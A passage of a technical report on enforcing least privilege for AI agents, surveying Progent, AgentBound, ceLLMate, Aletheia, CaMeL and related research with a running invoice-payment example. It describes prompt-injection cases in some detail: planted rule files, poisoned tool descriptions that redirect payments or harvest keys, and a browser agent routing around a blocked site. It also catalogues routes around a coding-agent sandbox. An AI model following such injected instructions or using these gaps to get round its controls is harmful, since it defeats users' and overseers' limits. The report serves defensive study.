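An agent can't prefer the less powerful of two tools if it doesn't know which one that is. Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, which attaches a visible price to authority. The agent permanently holds a small *baseline* of permissions. Its owner sets an *envelope*, the most it may ever request. A *ceiling* forbids some combinations outright, above all the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things outside. Anything above the baseline is a temporary lease, paid for from a budget that refills over time:

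**cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w), summed over the extra permissions held**

- w is the power of a permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when one of the three properties is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third at any price.
- h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

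In the paper's worked example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read public issues, which are untrusted input, so s is 1.5. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access would add a second property and raise s to 3, so reading and writing together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute.

An agent trying to save units holds read access for six minutes while it finds the fault, which uses 9 units. It then adds write access for six minutes, at about 14 units per minute because this is its second request, and returns both permissions when it finishes. The total is 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240 units and let the agent write for more than three times as long.

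An independent component issues the credentials and enforces the ceiling, the leases and the budget, so these limits hold even if the agent ignores the prices. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the absolute prices are arbitrary. The budget limits how much authority an agent holds for how long, but an agent can still do harm quickly, for example by leaking a file within seconds of getting access. The ceiling can also block legitimate work. A session that has read both public issues and private code can't publish anything, even when the task is to move some of that code into a public repository.

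The worked example is a simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible, so it can't show whether real models respond to prices. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, an overlapping team (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding labels such as "administer, cost 8/10" to tool descriptions and running eight models through 544 scenarios, with nothing enforced. The labels reduced premature use of over-powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or about half, while labels with irrelevant information had no such effect. On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. Showing prices therefore seems useful, but a limit is still needed.

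### When there is no smallest grant

MiniScope's search and the advice to give an agent as little permission as possible both depend on being able to tell which of two sufficient grants is smaller, but Xu shows that this is often impossible.

Call everything a grant allows its *footprint*. A grant is *sufficient* for a task if its footprint includes every operation the task needs. It is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that fits strictly inside its own. Suppose Maria's assistant only has to read an invoice, and her mail provider offers these permissions:

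| Permission | Footprint |
|---|---|
| `invoices.manage` | Read invoices, delete invoices |
| `mail.readonly` | Read invoices, read all other mail |
| `mail.full` | Read and delete invoices and all other mail |

All three are sufficient. `mail.full` isn't minimal, because it contains everything in either of the others. `invoices.manage` and `mail.readonly` are both minimal, since neither contains the other. A faulty assistant could destroy her invoices with `invoices.manage` or read her medical correspondence with `mail.readonly`. The principle of least privilege rules out `mail.full` but doesn't determine which of the other two to grant.

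This happens in real catalogues. To read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program can hold either of two minimal permissions:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

Xu checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had more than one minimal grant, compared with 3.2% of tasks on Google's interfaces. The 33.3% figure comes from only 24 tasks. The tasks were groups of related operations taken from the tables, so the rates might be higher or lower for agents doing real work.

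A numerical scale can hide the problem without solving it. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and it gives the same rating to 67.4% of the pairs that can't be ranked in one main type of access and 74.4% in the other. One such pair lets a program list and create authorizations for other applications. Both permissions are rated 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) and the other reaches 11. A cost model like MiniScope's will usually produce a single choice, but whoever set the costs has decided whether Maria should worry more about deletion or disclosure.

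Some of these choices are still clearly worse than others. Xu scored each grant by the number of operations it allows, the number that change something, the number of services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative functions. Xu then asked six leading models to pick the grant with the least additional authority from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Software could discard the worse options automatically. Choosing among the remaining options means deciding which risk to accept, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

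Whoever designs the catalogue can often remove the dilemma by adding a permission. If Maria's mail provider added `invoices.readonly`, the new permission's footprint would fit inside both of the competing ones. Xu estimates that intermediate permissions like this could resolve 41% to 67% of the unrankable pairs.

### Policies written by models

Writing a policy for every task is tedious, so people can ask a model to do it. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model sees the instruction and the environment, then writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs then check whether the task can succeed under the model's policy and whether an attack can.

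A policy therefore has to grant every permission the task needs and no others. As *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) summarises the result, leading models both left out permissions that the work required and granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter doesn't fix this. Suppose a policy for running a program's tests omits the configuration file that the tests load but includes the user's entire home directory. A stricter model might drop the home directory, but the tests would still fail. A more generous one might add the configuration file along with much else. The model has to work out what running the tests involves. Xu, Yan and colleagues also note that the task instruction alone doesn't determine which permissions are needed, because different agents solve the same task in different ways.

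Training may help a model decide which permissions its helpers need. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent had to judge a reported boundary change from satellite images, survey data and legal documents, and delegate parts of the work to helpers. An untrained model gave the image-analysis helper access to a whole directory and three tools for reading and searching it. A model trained to write narrower permissions gave that helper access to two image files, one metadata file and one reading tool. The trained model's helpers completed all five rounds of the task, compared with four for the untrained model's helpers. One case is too little to show that narrower permissions improve the work, but here they didn't stop the helpers from completing it.

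The model that writes the policy may not need to be large. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a classifier with only 355 million parameters that predicts which permissions a task needs from its description. After about fourteen minutes of training on one GPU, it matched a frontier model. Much of the unneeded access it still granted came from a few permissions, with database reads accounting for 34% of the severity-weighted total. The paper concludes that the list of permissions now needs more work than the classifier. If the list offers only `database_read` for the whole database, even a perfect prediction grants too much access to a task that needs only part of it.

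### Taking permissions away

The necessity of a permission can also be tested by removing it and running the task again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, do this to find malicious instructions in the rule files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In their example, a developer asks for a function to be renamed, and a planted rule tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine first. A language model translates the rule into three permissions, for reading the archive, running the file-transfer program and connecting to the machine. Aletheia then runs the task four times from the same starting point, once with all three permissions and once with each of them missing. It reports a permission as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

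- The finished program passes its tests when the agent has every permission.
- It also passes when this permission is missing.
- Removing the permission really took some access away.

The last condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may also read the folder that contains the archive, it can still read the archive after losing the separate permission to do so. A successful run is then no evidence that the task can be done without access to the archive.

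Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. A check took 44 seconds and cost 22 US cents on average. That is little for a file that many later tasks will use, but a lot to add to every small task.

Aletheia tests whether a task can do without each permission separately, so it doesn't necessarily find the smallest set of permissions the task needs. If an agent has two editing programs and can finish the work with either one, Aletheia reports both as unnecessary, even though removing both would make the task impossible. A failed run also doesn't prove that the missing permission was needed, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

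Shi and colleagues also stress that the result depends on the tests. Suppose someone tried the method on Maria's assistant with a simulated bank and a genuine invoice, and removed `find_contact`. The assistant would copy the account number from the email and the payment would reach the supplier, so the address book would appear unnecessary. A test would have to include a fraudulent invoice to show why the assistant needs the address book.

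## Where are an agent's actions checked before they take effect?

Once someone has decided which permissions a task needs, software has to check every action the agent attempts against them. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of *complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object at the moment of use. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a broad credential issued at the start of a task does the opposite, because it approves the agent's later actions in advance.

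The timing of a check matters when an action waits in a queue, because someone may withdraw permission in the meantime. Suppose that on Monday the assistant schedules Maria's payment for Friday, and on Wednesday she cancels the grant. If the bank checks the grant only when it accepts the order, the money still leaves on Friday. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem when someone withdraws approval for a queued message before it is sent.

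An *enforcement point* is a place where software can allow or block an action before it takes effect. There are four between the model and the outside world: the list of tools shown to the model, rules on each call, limits that the operating system puts on the programs behind the tools, and checks by the service that receives the request.

### Why an instruction is not a check

Writing "never pay more than 500 euros" in the prompt adds the instruction to the model's context, but the model still chooses the next call and no software checks that call against the limit. Lemkin's freeze on changes to his database was an instruction of this kind. Training makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block it either.

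Many coding agents load their standing instructions from a file in the project. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. Instructions can also disappear during a long task, because many harnesses replace older parts of the context with a summary when it gets too long. In another study the paper cites, these summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. Saving the constraints separately preserved most of them, but they were still text that the model might not follow.

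### The tools the model is shown

The harness writes the list of tools in the model's context, so it can leave out `pay` and refuse any call to a tool that isn't on the list. This adds little overhead and shortens the context. But the harness chooses the tools before it has the arguments of any call, so it can't use the list to allow a payment of 480 euros and block one of 4,800.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared their system of the same name with a filter that uses a model to identify which tools a task needs and removes the rest. Agents with the filter completed fewer tasks and fell for more attacks than agents with Progent. The filter could only remove a tool completely, which could make the task impossible, or allow every use of it, including the attacker's.

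An agent that loses a tool may also be able to get the same result with its other tools. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) barred a browser agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

### Rules on each call

Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call. Its policies consist of rules that allow or forbid calls to one tool under stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, match text patterns, and combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not". In the paper's notation, two rules for Maria's payment might look like this:

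```
forbid pay when { not (amount <= 1000) },
  fallback terminate execution

allow pay when { account == "DE89370400440532013000"
                 and currency == "EUR"
                 and amount <= 500 },
  fallback return "Payment not allowed"
```

The first is the firm's general limit on payments by software, and the second covers this errand. (Both need `pay` to take the amount as a number, whereas the earlier example sent it as text.) When the assistant calls `pay`, Progent does the following:

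1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the forbid rules first. If one matches, Progent blocks the call and carries out the rule's fallback, which can end the run, ask the user or return a message to the agent.
3. It then tests the allow rules, and lets the call through if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call and suggests that the agent try other tools or arguments.

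Progent allows a payment of 480 euros to the supplier, but ends the run if the assistant tries to pay 4,800 euros. A payment of 700 euros, or one to a different account, matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it and the assistant can try something else. These decisions don't use a model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

The conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call, so two payments of 480 euros would each pass. Zhou and Zhang describe other monitors that record earlier calls and can enforce budgets or a required order of calls. Without such a monitor, Maria has to rely on the bank to limit the total.

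### Widening a policy

In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from Maria's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. This policy might allow the assistant only to read mail from the supplier and look the supplier up in her address book. After the lookup, the model knows the account number and can propose adding the payment rule.

An attacker could try to use the same process to add a permission. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P, and applies it automatically only if

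**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

where A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, checks whether P′ would allow any call that P blocks. If so, the change needs approval. Lowering the cap from 500 to 480 euros needs none. Raising it to 600 does, and so does replacing one account number with another, because the new policy would allow a payment that the old one blocked.

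The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes. Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the first policy allowed payments of up to 500 euros to any account. A fraudulent email could lead the model to propose allowing payments only to the thief's account, and Progent would accept the change automatically because the new policy allows nothing the first one didn't.

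*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that an attack hidden in a tool's result might lead Progent's update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver blocks such a change unless it is approved, but a person or a setting still has to refuse it.

### Progent's results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data that the tools return. The May 2026 version of the Progent paper reports these results, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of policies:

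| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Updates to the agents' permissions improved security even when the system approved every update that added permissions, probably because most updates removed them. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

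For the 0% figure, Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who never gives the agent unrestricted use of a sensitive tool such as `send_money` and never adds an attacker's address to a list of recipients. Real users may approve such changes. The figure also excludes two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop attacks that use only calls the task needs.

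Progent lowers the attack success rate by fewer percentage points on stronger models because fewer of these attacks succeed against them without it. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Attacks written to manipulate the policy updates raised the rate only slightly, even when the updates were approved automatically.

A rule on a call can't take into account why the agent made it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFEHARNESS* that a guard outside the harness can inspect the call but not the poisoned text that led to it. Their system works inside the harness, where it can track the sources of text, and uses a second model to judge doubtful calls. It checks permissions first, so the second model doesn't have to judge calls that the system would refuse anyway.

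### Confining the programs behind the tools

A tool server on Maria's computer is an ordinary program, and by default it can connect to any website and read any file she can. The operating system can restrict what such a program does once it is running, which rules on calls don't do.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies this to MCP servers with a system modelled on Android's app permissions. Each server comes with a *manifest*, a file listing the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves specific folders, web addresses and settings. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that has only the approved folders and settings, behind a firewall that blocks connections to any address the user hasn't approved. The server's own code doesn't have to change.

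Among 296 popular servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, according to manifests that a language model wrote from their code. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. Most developers never replied, and the reported figure matches 17 acceptances out of 21 replies.

Bühler and colleagues also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight servers and some of the several attacks on a ninth. The attacks on the other five stayed within the permitted access or didn't involve files, networks or other system resources. Confinement added roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds when a server started and less than a millisecond on average to each later operation. These delays are very short compared with the time a model takes to choose its next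 step.

### The sandbox of a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to confine because they need general tools, such as a shell and a compiler. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a commercial coding agent that works on a program for simulating fluid flow. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

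The harness offers two kinds of protection. Its permission rules match the text of commands and file paths, and its sandbox restricts which paths shell commands can open. The agent also runs in a container, which doesn't help here because the whole project is inside it. Roy lists 15 ways for the contents of a protected file to reach the agent:

| What blocks the route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
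| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

If an agent runs a short script that opens a protected file, the permission rules don't block it because the command doesn't match any forbidden pattern, but the sandbox does. The sandbox doesn't cover the harness's built-in tool for reading files, so only the permission rules stop that tool from opening the file. Neither stops an MCP server from reading the file, or the compiler from printing it instead of compiling it.

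Roy tried only two of the 15 routes and classified the rest from the settings, the vendor's documentation and the way shells work. The table therefore describes the gaps in one installation and doesn't measure the share of attacks that would succeed.

The rules also interfered with ordinary work. In seven weeks the harness refused 64 calls. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together, and the harness refused the whole chain because one command mentioned something protected. Keeping the rules up to date also took effort, as the list of forbidden patterns grew from 14 to 586 over five weeks. The last revision added no new commands, but extended the rules for 15 existing ones to a file the earlier rules had missed.

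Neither mechanism can detect whether the compiler or the agent will use what a command reads. An administrator could add an operating system rule that lets only the compiler open the files, but the compiler could still print their contents for the agent. Roy also considers moving the files and the build to a separate account that the agent can't access. That account would need a rule for how much of each error message to return. A full message may quote a protected line, but the agent can't correct its code if it learns only that the build failed.

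### Requests from a browser

Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, checks the requests that the browser sends to a website rather than the agent's clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning. On Amazon, for example, placing an order always sends a request to an address that contains `place-order`, whichever button the agent clicks.

ceLLMate needs an *agent sitemap* to interpret these requests. The sitemap is a list that translates a website's requests into actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The site's developers would publish it, and they or another trusted party would write policies for those actions. Suppose Maria asks the agent to spend at most 50 dollars. A language model selects the relevant policies and fills in the limit, Maria confirms them, and a browser extension enforces them. When the agent tries to order, the extension compares the total on the checkout page with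 her limit. It can also count orders to stop the agent from placing two orders of 49 dollars each.

The models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. Meng and colleagues also ran 12 scripts that acted as a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and ceLLMate blocked them all. Each script attempted something the policy excluded, so this test doesn't cover misuse of permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to comment on a software issue can still post a harmful comment.

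The extension made a series of page loads 7.25% slower with 100 sitemap entries and 15% slower with 300. It doesn't interpret WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. ceLLMate may also fail to protect actions that are missing from a sitemap. Meng and colleagues expect websites to publish sitemaps to protect their customers, but Amazon's dispute with Perplexity suggests that some companies would rather keep agents out.

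### The service that receives the request

The bank is the last party that can stop Maria's payment. It can apply the same limits whether the request comes from `pay`, a browser or a stolen token, as long as it can tell that the request isn't from Maria herself. It also has information that the earlier checks lack, such as the balance and how much the assistant has already spent.

A system that checks an action before it takes effect must still make sure that the action reaches the same object that was checked. Suppose an agent asks to pay a saved payee called "Supplier", and someone changes the account number behind that name after the check but before the transfer. ZTAC, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, addresses this problem by working out which object a request refers to, then checking at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

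The bank can't protect anything that doesn't pass through it. If the assistant sends the contents of Maria's mailbox to a stranger, the bank can't stop it. Maria also can't set detailed limits unless the bank builds support for them, and many services don't offer them.

### Why one check isn't enough

One of the malicious servers in AgentBound's tests poses as a connection to Google Maps. The agent asks it for details about a place, using an ordinary place identifier. The call looks normal, so it would pass any reasonable rule on names and arguments. But the server's code secretly assembles an internet address and sends the request there instead of to Google. AgentBound's firewall blocks the connection because that address isn't on its list of allowed addresses.

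In another test, the tool description of a server that tells the time instructs the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different recipient. The separate server that makes the transfers still connects to its usual address, so AgentBound allows the transfer. A Progent rule that allows transfers only to a set recipient would block it.

Maria's payment could fail in a third way if someone has tampered with the server behind `pay`. The assistant supplies the right account and amount, but the server sends the bank a thief's account number over its normal connection. The call satisfies Progent's rule and the firewall allows the connection, so only the bank can stop the payment.

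| Attack | Rule on the call | Operating-system limits | Service with a detailed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map server contacts a hidden address | Passes | Blocked | Never receives the request |
| A poisoned description changes the recipient | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| The `pay` server changes the account number | Passes | Passes | Blocked |

Shi and colleagues check tool calls because an agent affects the outside world only through those calls. Christodorescu and colleagues caution that checking only tool calls can leave gaps. The map server example supports their caution, since what the server actually does differs from what the call describes.

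### What the guarantees assume

Rules on tool calls assume that tools do what their descriptions say. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones. A tool can also change after someone has approved it. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool whose description changes after the third call to tell the agent to collect secret keys from a configuration file. Signed, versioned descriptions, which Zhou and Zhang also discuss, would reveal such a change, but not necessarily new code behind an unchanged description.

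The agent must also have no way around the check. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent, but then it can't check the agent's built-in tools. According to documentation that Roy quotes, the coding tool Cursor lets users list files to keep from its agent, but can't stop the agent's terminal or MCP tools from reading them. An agent that can edit its own permission settings can also get around the rules, so Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing approvals and logs where the agent can't change them. The confinement software may also have flaws, as did the package service that OpenAI's agents broke through in July.

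Finally, the rules have to express what the user meant. In one ceLLMate test, the task was to create a wishlist and add a sofa under $300. The model picked a policy for adding items to the shopping cart under a price limit, apparently because the task mentioned a price. A confirmation screen might catch a mistake like that, but it wouldn't reveal that the account listed for the supplier in Maria's address book belongs to a thief.

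## How can an agent be misled without exceeding its permissions?

An assistant tricked into paying a thief listed in Maria's address book stays within its permissions. It is a *confused deputy*, a program misled into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records in the 1970s.

### The compiler and the billing file

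Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story that he calls nearly true because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

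The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open BILL because of the compiler's licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since some people may be entitled to write there. If it refused only BILL, the other sensitive files would stay exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

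The compiler held authority from two sources. The user's authority was meant for the debugging output, and the licence was meant for the statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two. But some programs soon needed more than two, and the system had other access rules unrelated to files.

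The intersection rule would protect BILL, because the user has no right to write to it. But the user has no right to write to STAT either, so the compiler could no longer save its statistics.

### A name and a right in one token

Hardy's solution uses what this report calls *capability tokens*, unforgeable credentials that each name a resource and the operations the holder may perform on it. The compiler gets one token for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes each kind of data with the token meant for it and never handles a file name. The user has no token for BILL to pass on, and the compiler doesn't have one either.

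This is the difference between `cp`, which receives file names as text, and `cat`, which receives files that are already open. Hardy's company later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. Hardy reports that such systems usually turned out smaller than conventional ones because the tokens replaced so many separate mechanisms, although he had feared that the tokens would fill most of the storage.

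### The same mistake with an invoice

Suppose Maria's assistant holds a token with the scope `payments:create`, and the emailed invoice names an account that doesn't belong to the supplier. The assistant copies the account number and calls `pay`. The bank sends the money because the token is valid and its scope permits the payment. Whoever wrote the email has chosen where Maria's money goes, just as the user at Tymshare chose which file the compiler overwrote.

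Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses the user's authority to follow instructions in outside content. They recommend keeping the record of who passed authority to whom separate from the record of where each piece of information came from. The bank's credential check covers only the record of authority.

An email can mislead the assistant by containing instructions addressed to it or by giving a false account number. The false number is ordinary invoice fraud, and it might fool Maria too.

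Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that injected instructions work because a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and can't reliably use an instruction's source to judge whether it matters. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

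A model that ignored every instruction in its data would also be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent summarising a software issue may also read that the issue depends on another, and sensibly decide to summarise both. Whether such a change of plan helps or harms depends on who wrote the text that caused it and how far the agent departs from the task. The researchers compare the situation to a web page that loads code from other sites. Browsers restrict such code according to its origin, but agents usually lack reliable information about where an instruction came from.

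A capability token that names the supplier's account would stop the fraudulent payment, but tokens alone don't solve the general problem. In Hardy's design, the compiler's code fixes which token goes with which output, whereas an agent's model chooses the token and the arguments after reading the email.

Suppose the assistant has one token for paying the supplier, one for paying Maria's landlord and one for emailing the supplier. Text in an email might lead it to pay the landlord early, or to paste Maria's private correspondence into the confirmation it emails to the supplier. Each call would use a valid token for its intended operation. The email token fixes the recipient but lets the model choose the message's contents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a sandbox permits email, a plausible message can still carry sensitive data out.

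### Willison's dangerous combination

An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker may have written, and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Access to a mailbox meets the first two conditions, since a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it. The agent can then send data out through any web request, including one that loads an image, or through a link that the user clicks.

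Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft. The vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the channel the data left through. Users who combine tools from different sources through MCP don't get such a fix, so he advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

That advice rules out a lot of useful work. Bowley's *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* lists invoices as private data and supplier documents as untrusted inputs. An accounts payable assistant needs both, and usually has to write to suppliers as well.

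The combination also covers only data theft. An assistant that reads a thief's text and can make payments can be misled into paying the thief's account without revealing any secret.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such payments by widening the third property. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

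- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Applied to Maria's assistant, each permitted pair leaves some risk:

| Properties kept | How the assistant would work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
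| Untrusted input and sensitive access | It reads all her mail, but she approves every payment and message | It presents the thief's account as the supplier's, and she approves |
| Untrusted input and external action | It reads outside text and uses the web, without access to her mailbox or bank | It can't pay the invoice, and an attacker may use it to post spam |
| Sensitive access and external action | It reads mail only from senders she trusts, and pays by itself | A thief takes over the supplier's mailbox |

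Meta's diagram labels every pair "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), but the accompanying text states that the rule doesn't protect against spam, the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. The text also lists misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of prompt injection, though a wrong account number could cost Maria 480 euros.

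The vendor Evoke Security (2025) objects that approval shifts the burden to the user. Meta itself expects the rule to suit some tasks poorly, such as background processes where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

The rule can also be stricter than necessary because it applies to a whole session. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through, for example by searching the web first and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. Changing configuration doesn't help with an invoice, because the assistant has to read it before paying. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, the rule requires supervision even for a payment whose details all come from Maria's address book.

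### Labels on data

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, tracks each piece of data separately. Software attaches labels to data and checks them before an action. An *integrity* label shows whether the data is trusted, and a *confidentiality* label shows who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

**trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted**

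**{Maria, supplier} ⊔ {Maria, bookkeeper} = {Maria}**

The symbol ⊔, called the join, means the combined label. The sets in the second line list permitted readers. If the assistant summarizes an email that Maria and the supplier may read and a ledger that Maria and her bookkeeper may read, only Maria may read the summary.

Labels allow rules about where a value came from. A Progent rule for Maria's payment has to contain the supplier's account number, but a rule that uses labels can instead require that the number come from the address book.

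Language models make this tracking harder because once an untrusted email is in a model's context, it may influence any word the model then produces. The safe assumption is that everything the model writes afterwards is untrusted. Under that assumption, a simple agent that reads one such email could not make any more payments in that session. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

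### Maria's invoice in CaMeL

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines two models with an interpreter. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan. The *quarantined* model reads the untrusted data and extracts the information the plan needs, but it has no tools.

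For Maria's errand, the privileged model might write this:

```python
email = read_mail(sender="supplier")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and invoice number", email)
contact = find_contact("supplier")
pay(account=contact.account, amount=invoice.amount,
    currency="EUR", reference=invoice.number)
```

The interpreter runs the lines in order. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. (CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", but they describe data and don't work like Hardy's tokens.) Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the arguments with their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. When the plan reaches `pay`, the tags are:

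| Argument | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| `account` | Maria's address book | Yes, if her firm treats the address book as trusted |
| `amount` | The email, through the quarantined model | No |
| `currency` | The plan | Yes |
| `reference` | The email, through the quarantined model | No |

Suppose the firm's policy requires a trusted account number and an amount of at most 500 euros, and the email contains an instruction to pay a different account. Only the quarantined model reads that instruction. That model can't call `pay` or add a line to the plan, but it might return a wrong amount. At worst, the firm pays the real supplier 500 euros, which is 20 euros too much.

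If the privileged model had mistakenly written `invoice.account` instead of `contact.account`, the plan would take the account number from the email. The interpreter would detect the untrusted source and block the payment.

A stricter policy would prevent the overpayment too. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules allows a transfer only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. As with Conseca's policies, Maria would then have to confirm even the correct amount, because it appears only in the email.

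The privileged model writes the plan before it sees any results, so it needs their format in advance. Tool descriptions often omit the format because an ordinary agent can work it out from the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add the missing formats to every tool in its tests, and treats this as a modest, one-time task for each set of tools. A greater limitation is that the plan can't change in response to what the tools return. If Maria says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the steps.

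CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire plan before any tool runs, using rules about the order of steps. For Maria, a rule could be:

**A[¬call_pay U find_contact_called]**

This means that on every path through the plan (A), the assistant makes no payment until (U) it has looked up the contact. If a plan breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model a path that breaks it and prompts it to repair the plan. In a simulated security team's workflow, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had designed most of the rules in this test so that CaMeL couldn't express them, so the result shows that the two systems differ but not how often the difference would matter.

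### How Fides hides untrusted text

Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, chooses its next step after each result, like an ordinary agent. It works as follows:

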